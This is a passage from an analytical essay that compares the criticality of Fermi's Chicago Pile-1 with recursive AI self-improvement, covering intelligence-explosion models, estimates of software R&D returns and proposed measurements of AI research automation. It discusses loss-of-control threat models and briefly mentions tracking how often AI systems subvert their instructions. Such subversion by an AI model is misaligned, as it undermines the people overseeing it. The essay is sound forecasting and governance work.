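The pile's data support the premise about extrapolation. Activity at the centre rose from 4,400 counts per minute at layer 51 to 12,400 at layer 54. Anyone projecting the same growth forward would have expected about 35,000 at layer 57, but with the cadmium out, the count there would have kept climbing instead of settling at any level. Fermi avoided this mistake by plotting R²/A, which he knew to do because he had a theory of how neutrons multiply and leak.

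But progress did not look slow to the people building the pile, who had watched k∞ climb past 1 and then R²/A fall towards zero. The public did experience a sudden jump, from the headlines of 1939 to Hiroshima. The threshold explains only part of the public's surprise, because censorship had hidden the work since mid-1940.

A process can also cross a threshold without a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that people have rightly become less confident in an abrupt takeoff, but that many of Yudkowsky's older arguments also support a fast, continuous one. The number of neutrons in Fermi's pile likewise increased smoothly after k passed 1. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell speaks of a "loss-of-control transition" but adds that "these are not sharp transitions".

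In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another essay in the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people stacking the bricks with no theory. A character called Salviati warns that self-reinforcing processes tend to explode if pushed far enough. Simplicio answers that every process hits a limit, and that scientists can't agree where the danger begins. Salviati replies that the limit need not be low, and that disagreement among worried scientists is a reason to stop until somebody understands the process.

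The reply is sensible, but people without a theory could hardly have reached the threshold with those materials, because doing so required lumps of uranium in unusually pure graphite. The physicists needed their understanding to make the pile work at all, as well as to keep it safe. The pile is therefore not an example of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which is that AI developers will cross a dangerous threshold without that kind of understanding. They also mention a closer example, Castle Bravo, the 1954 bomb test with three times the expected yield.

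### Knowing that, without knowing when

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Szilard more carefully. He saw before almost anyone that nuclear weapons were possible, but he could not have told Roosevelt in his 1939 letter that the first would be ready in six years. The timing of AI progress has also been hard to forecast. In 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the first "truly general AI" for 2049. Its forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of achieving a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so that July. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that not knowing when this sort of AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away, and that people have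 to be able to act without knowing the date.

This is right about 1939, but Szilard was less certain than it suggests, since he had given up on the chain reaction only weeks before he heard of fission. The date of the first bomb also became easier to predict once physicists had measured the reaction and the government was paying for the factories. Bush's forecast, made in late 1942, was off by only about six months.

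### How often technology jumps

An argument from the bomb relies on one vivid case, which people remember because of how it ended. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search for other cases by the research group AI Impacts, which looked through 37 technological trends for sudden departures from past progress. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of where past rates of progress would have taken it, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the Paris Gun of 1918 and nuclear weapons. Five more put a trend between ten and a hundred years ahead.

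The measure for explosives was the weight of TNT needed to match the effect of one unit weight of the explosive. This figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500 with the Nagasaki bomb. At the earlier rate of two doublings per thousand years, that jump of about 11 doublings would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* gives a figure of about 7,000 years. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness.

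Grace found an average of 0.001 large jumps per trend per year, or about a 5 percent chance of one in fifty years. This is probably too high for technology in general, because the group picked many trends that people already suspected of jumping. AI Impacts (2015) warns that the project does not rigorously estimate how common jumps are. Still, the project raised Grace's estimate of how common they are, since 32 percent of the trends contained at least one large jump. The AI trends were smoother. Progress in computer chess, for example, was so steady that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out.

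Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that an average over bridges, ships and cotton gins is weak evidence about a process with a threshold. Grace lists a threshold among four features that might explain the bomb's leap. The others are a new physical phenomenon, massive investment and how late people understood the possibility. The jump at a threshold can also sometimes be forecast. Aircraft gained speed for years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic. Once they could, in 1919, the record crossing immediately became about four times faster, and someone tracking both speed and range could have predicted the jump.

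Commenters on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a LessWrong post, disagree about what made the bomb sudden. One calls it a mistake to credit only the physics of a supercritical mass, because producing uranium and plutonium on a large scale was also part of the achievement. Another objects that anyone can make a jump disappear by choosing the right measure and period. The history mostly supports the first commenter, because although physics explains the leap in energy per kilogram, the date of the bomb depended on the factories that produced the uranium and plutonium.

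### Bricks and researchers

A pile's multiplication factor, k, depends on its materials and their arrangement, and physicists could measure it and expect the same result the next day. Research has no such constant, because the return on one discovery depends on how many easy ones remain, and researchers who get stuck try something else. Companies and governments also react to forecasts, as governments did in 1939.

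Yudkowsky accepts much of this and finds it worrying. An AI seeking to improve itself might well work around whatever holds it back, whereas the bricks in a pile do not push the cadmium rod back out. He therefore thinks the problem is more like economics than physics, and would rather study the underlying mechanisms than compare AI with past events. An adaptable process could get past obstacles that would stop a chain reaction, or it could run out of easy improvements, and the example of the pile does not show which is more likely.

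### Precaution without the analogy

One can argue for early precaution without the history of Rutherford and Szilard, as Russell does in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution. The argument requires a non-negligible chance of disaster and a precaution whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Rutherford's mistake is relevant only to the chance of disaster, and there are better ways to estimate that.

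The nuclear history is more useful as a warning that precautions can go wrong. The £2,000 search of the elements that Szilard proposed would have been cheap and harmless. But his approach to Roosevelt, which was also a precaution, helped start the programme that produced the war's only atomic bombs. It was meant to guard against a German bomb, which Germany never came close to building.

Scholars have drawn other lessons from the same period. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such studies, Ord infers from wartime leaks that safety research cannot wait until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be too close behind to leave time for it. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study radical proposals for controlling nuclear weapons.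 These proposals failed but, according to the review, widened the range of ideas that people can consider for AI.

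## Whether self-sustaining AI research has a measurable threshold

Economists developed an equation for the kind of return that Yudkowsky compared with k. They used it to study economic growth, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that do AI research. The equation also has a threshold at 1, which r, the returns to software R&D, has to exceed.

### The model behind r

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, starts from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the law reads

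growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

where ^ means "to the power of". The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better, and θ is a constant.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. E then rises in proportion to A, and

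growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

If r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

Researchers can estimate r before anyone automates research. When human effort grows steadily, the growth of A settles where the benefit of extra effort just offsets the extra difficulty:

λ × (growth rate of E) = β × (growth rate of A).

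r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every 10 months and effort doubles every 12 months, r is 1.2.

Under full automation, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. The table takes λ as 1 and lets the first doubling take a month:

| Doubling | Days at r = 0.7 | Days at r = 1 | Days at r = 1.2 |
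| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 41 | 30 | 27 |
| 3rd | 55 | 30 | 24 |
| 4th | 74 | 30 | 22 |
| 5th | 100 | 30 | 19 |
| 10th | 441 | 30 | 11 |
| All ten together | about 4.5 years | 10 months | about 6 months |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through the case of r = 0.7 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In that case, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before. At r = 1.2, each takes 11 percent less time, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 279 days. Nobody expects that, since software must eventually approach some limit. A smaller λ brings both cases closer to steady growth without moving the threshold. With λ at 0.5, each doubling at r = 0.7 takes 16 percent longer than the one before.

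In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. The exponent includes the added 1 because Ord writes the law for the rate of change of A instead of its growth rate. Ord's r exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does, but the two values can otherwise differ. With λ at 1, a λ/β of 0.7 corresponds to 0.57 on Ord's scale, and 1.2 corresponds to 1.17. The published estimates of r are all estimates of λ/β.

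### How r differs from k

| | Below 1 | Equal to 1 | Above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k | The chain dies out | The chain continues steadily | Exponential growth |
| r | Progress continues but decelerates | Exponential growth | Faster than exponential growth |

The multiplication factor k determines whether the number of neutrons rises or falls. Software improves at any value of r, but its growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. An r above 1 would resemble a pile whose k increases as the neutrons multiply. With r below 1, k would start above 1 and fall towards 1 without reaching it.

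Falling short of the threshold therefore matters much less for AI than it did for Fermi. A pile with k at 0.99 is useless as a reactor, but in the table's example, fully automated research with r at 0.7 would improve software about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson estimate very roughly that better software and more hardware together now increase the capacity of leading AI systems by the same factor each year.

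The model also applies only once AI does essentially all the research. Full automation does not guarantee that r is above 1, although Good treated it as though it did when he argued for an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of r

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes and estimate how much each one adds to the program's rating. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1.

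For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years. It measured effort by counting the people who published on each subject. Eth and Davidson give the central estimates:

| Kind of software | r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under given constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
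| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

None of the four estimates is significantly above 1. The vision estimate is based on how much computing power training takes, and the reinforcement learning estimate on how much data it takes. Neither measure is quite the same as the efficiency in the model, which determines how many AI researchers a computer can run. Still, software looks much more favourable than research in general. Epoch AI estimates an r of about 0.25 for the whole American economy.

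Davidson and Thomas Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from Epoch AI's estimates and adjusted them for limited computing power and for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous. From this they concluded that there was about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation.

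That percentage depends heavily on the ends of the range. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the chance that r exceeds 1 is ln 3.6 ÷ ln 9, or 58 percent. A range from 0.3 to 2.7 is just as wide on that scale but would give 45 percent. They acknowledge that the inputs involved a lot of guesswork. Their range for r covers a factor of nine, compared with a factor of about two for the k∞ that Fermi could calculate before the exponential piles.

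More data of the same kind may not narrow the estimate of r much. A count of papers on language models misses ideas that came from computer vision, and a count of staff at AI companies misses academic research. If the true effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, r is higher than estimated. The law itself is also a problem, because Jones wrote it for an economy whose research inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas Davidson and Houlden assume that automation multiplies research labour by 900 almost at once. The law sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many would make infinite progress immediately.

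Experiments could avoid some of these problems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose varying AI labour instead of human labour. A company could also ask its managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.

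### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The strongest disagreement about r concerns experiments, which need computing power as well as ideas. Davidson and Houlden represent research input as

(research labour)^α × (computing power for experiments)^(1 − α).

With computing power fixed, doubling the labour multiplies the input by only 2^α, and r becomes λα/β.

If companies spend their money sensibly, α should roughly equal labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Before multiplying by α, they estimate r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. Multiplying by a third gives an r of 0.33, at which progress would slow quickly. The same adjustment lowers the estimate for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.5, and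 only the estimate for satisfiability solvers stays above 1.

A more pessimistic formula puts an absolute cap on the speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case in which even unlimited superintelligent labour makes software progress only about 30 times faster. With equal weight on labour L and computing power C, the formula is

research input = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

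When ρ is negative, the labour term vanishes as L grows, which leaves a cap of C × 2^(−1/ρ). The cap is 4 times C if ρ is −0.5, 32 times C if ρ is −0.2, and 1,024 times C if ρ is −0.1. Cunningham and colleagues know of only one attempt to estimate how well labour can replace computing power, and they describe it as inconclusive.

One reply to the pessimists is that the ratio of computing power to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without halting research, which suggests that ρ is close to zero. This reply is weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, because the computing power for such experiments has grown along with the models. Eth and Davidson also point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers could run more experiments every year.

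Improvements that help only at large scale pose a less familiar difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithms improved training efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, better algorithms might soon stop helping on a fixed stock of hardware, and estimates of r based on past progress would be too high for a software-only loop.

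In practice, though, computing power will not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, adds links between fields of research and lets higher economic output pay for more research. Growth can then accelerate even if no single feedback loop is strong enough to cause this by itself. That would probably take longer, because building chip factories takes time.

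### Generation time

The figure of 279 days for r = 1.2 is calculated as if each improvement fed back at once. In reality, a person or an AI system has to test each idea and train a successor before the gain feeds back. Ord examines what happens when each turn of the loop takes time.

A stays finite after any finite number of turns, however much each turn adds. It can become infinite by a particular date only if infinitely many turns fit in before then, so the turns have to shorten quickly enough. Turns lasting 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to two years. Turns lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

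At r = 1.2, every doubling from the twentieth onwards would fall within the last 31 days. If training a successor takes a month, all of those doublings would have to come from a single generation.

Ord thinks generation times will very probably reach a minimum. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades to design, and a better way of training models takes months. Software around an existing model can change in seconds, but it accounts for only a small part of how good the model is at research. Once generations stop getting shorter, growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation multiplies A by more than the last. If each multiplies A by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but faster than before.

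This removes the infinity, which hardly anyone took literally, but progress still accelerates. It also shows why r alone cannot determine the pace of progress, just as k alone could not determine how fast the reaction grew in the Chicago pile. Ord notes that AI progress could become dangerously fast with no change in the shape of the curve, because a tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year. He suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their generations take, which would be much easier than measuring r.

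Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion, since r may later rise or fall. This is true if an explosion means growth towards infinity. But if AI were already doing all the research, a measured r of 1.3 would mean that progress was accelerating at that moment, which a government would want to know.

### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

Because r assumes full automation, it says little about a laboratory in which people and AI systems share the work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a threshold number for that situation:

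R_AI = χa/σ.

Here a is how strongly a small gain in AI research ability raises later research productivity, and χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and the training of a successor. σ is how fast further progress gets harder. When R_AI is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Below 1 the effect fades, although research continues. If AI does all the research and χ is 1, a equals λ and σ equals β, so R_AI equals r.

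Burtsev shows that R_AI can pass 1 without any visible change. Just above the threshold, the effect of an extra improvement grows at a rate of about

vσ(R_AI − 1) ÷ (1 + vσR_AI τ),

where v is the current pace of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement feeds back. In Burtsev's reference case, vσ starts at one twelfth per year and τ is half a year. With R_AI at 1.1 the rate is 0.8 percent a year, and the effect takes almost 90 years to double. If research moved ten times faster, it would take about 12 years. Nobody could pick out either from a graph of test scores.

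Fast progress is also possible below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R_AI never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. With the strongest feedback Burtsev tried, superintelligence arrives in five years. These results are not forecasts, because nobody has directly estimated the parameters that distinguish the cases.

Unlike a single pile, the AI industry is made up of companies that learn from one another, so the industry can be above the threshold while every company in it is below. If two companies' internal loops each give an R_AI of 0.8, and each company gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements, their combined R_AI is 1.1. An inspector who measured only one company's internal loop would miss that the two together are above the threshold.

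R_AI can also fall back below 1 after rising above it, as the easy improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. For example, if training consists of two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, the total saving can never exceed half. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other step too.

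### The closest thing to a measured k

Cunningham and colleagues have come nearest to putting a number on the loop as it runs today. They split it into three links and require that

r × (research effort gained per unit of AI capability) × (capability gained per unit of software efficiency) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They set r to 1. They set the last link to 6.5 because models have gained about 6.5 points on the index whenever training compute rose by a factor of e (about 2.72), and they assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does. The middle link then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise research effort by at least about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

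To estimate the actual figure, they took a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent, there was no clear evidence of any benefit. Between the model of that month and Opus 4.8 the index rose by 16 points, and

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

so each point was worth about 9 percent. Putting this into the condition gives 1 × (ln 4 ÷ 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, well below 1.

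Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a smaller gain would lower the result. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, in which case an average since early 2025 understates the current value. The 16 points are also approximate, because the survey concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The choice of r matters just as much. It comes from dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs, and the paper lists estimates of efficiency growth from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models. Using both ends of that range, and two values for the productivity gain, gives this:

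| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Productivity gain of 2 times | Productivity gain of 4 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Replacing one input with a different published figure can move the answer across the threshold. Two of the paper's authors acknowledge this weakness in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress.

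The paper also gives a way to estimate the middle link from company accounts. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a factor between 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of an existing one. For the estimate to reach 0.15, the share would have to be at least half of research spending if the factor is 0.3, and practically all of it if the factor is 0.15. The paper reports finding no published data on the share.

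### Looking for a neutron count

Fermi could calculate from a neutron count how far a reactor was from the critical point because he had a formula connecting the two. Several measurements of AI research rise as automation advances, much as the neutron count rose as the reactor approached that point, but we have no formula for calculating from them how far AI research is from sustaining itself.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The leading models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and Ord describes the growth in horizons in recent years as exponential or perhaps faster. METR has since reported that the AI capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

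A time horizon measures how reliably an AI system gets through long tasks. If a system were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, a one-hour horizon would mean a 50 percent chance of failure per hour, and a ten-hour horizon a chance of about 7 percent. Ord compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs between breakdowns. The horizon could become infinite once AI stopped failing at the kinds of task in the test, even if AI still lacked the creativity or the ability to keep learning that research may need. The horizon also grows for several reasons, including more computing power and more human researchers, so we cannot tell from the horizon alone how much of its growth comes from feedback.

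Other measurements are closer to actual research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. This suggests that AI's research decisions are improving, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up research.

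A company could also count how many of the research tasks staff assign to AI agents are completed without help. Completing half of them would not mean that k was 0.5, although the formulas are similar. If AI did half of all research work instantly, research would go 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2, times as fast, which has the same form as the formula for subcritical multiplication. But even if AI did all the research, whether progress accelerated would still depend on r. The count also would not give AI's share of all research, because staff would presumably assign AI the tasks they thought it could manage.

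Cunningham and colleagues also quote a figure relevant to the missing spending share. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The size of the share can't be worked out from this growth alone, because it could have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measurements that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They think existing tests fall short because most cover software engineering and leave out choosing what to investigate, and because a system that scores well may not make a real team more productive. Some of the proposed measurements would help show how far automation has gone, such as how researchers spend their time and how many of them a company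 employs. Others concern human control, such as how often AI systems subvert their instructions and which important decisions people leave to them.

Three of the 14 could be used directly in Cunningham and colleagues' formula: the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour. Chan and colleagues consider all three fairly easy for companies to collect. But they measure inputs to the loop, and calculating k also requires knowing its output.

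### Looking for a test pile

An exponential pile let Fermi measure k∞ safely, because a small stack of uranium and graphite had the same k∞ as a large one of the same design. An equivalent test in which a small language model improves its own training would probably fail, because the model would be too weak to do the research needed to keep improving itself. A strong model could work on improving a small one, but Gundlach's results suggest that what helps a small model may not show what would help a large one.

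A company could instead test the most uncertain link by itself. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity. Half the teams might use one model and half a slightly better one, with everything else equal. If the models were one point apart on the index, researchers would have to distinguish a 15 percent gain from a 9 percent gain. Assuming, for illustration, that the output of similar teams varies with a standard deviation of 50 percent, separating the two gains by two standard errors would take about 550 teams in each group, far more than any AI company is likely to have.

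The test would be much easier with models five points apart, because gains of 9 percent a point compound to 54 percent over five points, and gains of 15 percent compound to 101 percent. On the same assumption, about ten teams in each group would be enough. The company would still need a fair way to score research progress, and it would have to keep half its teams on an outdated model for months while its competitors used their best models.
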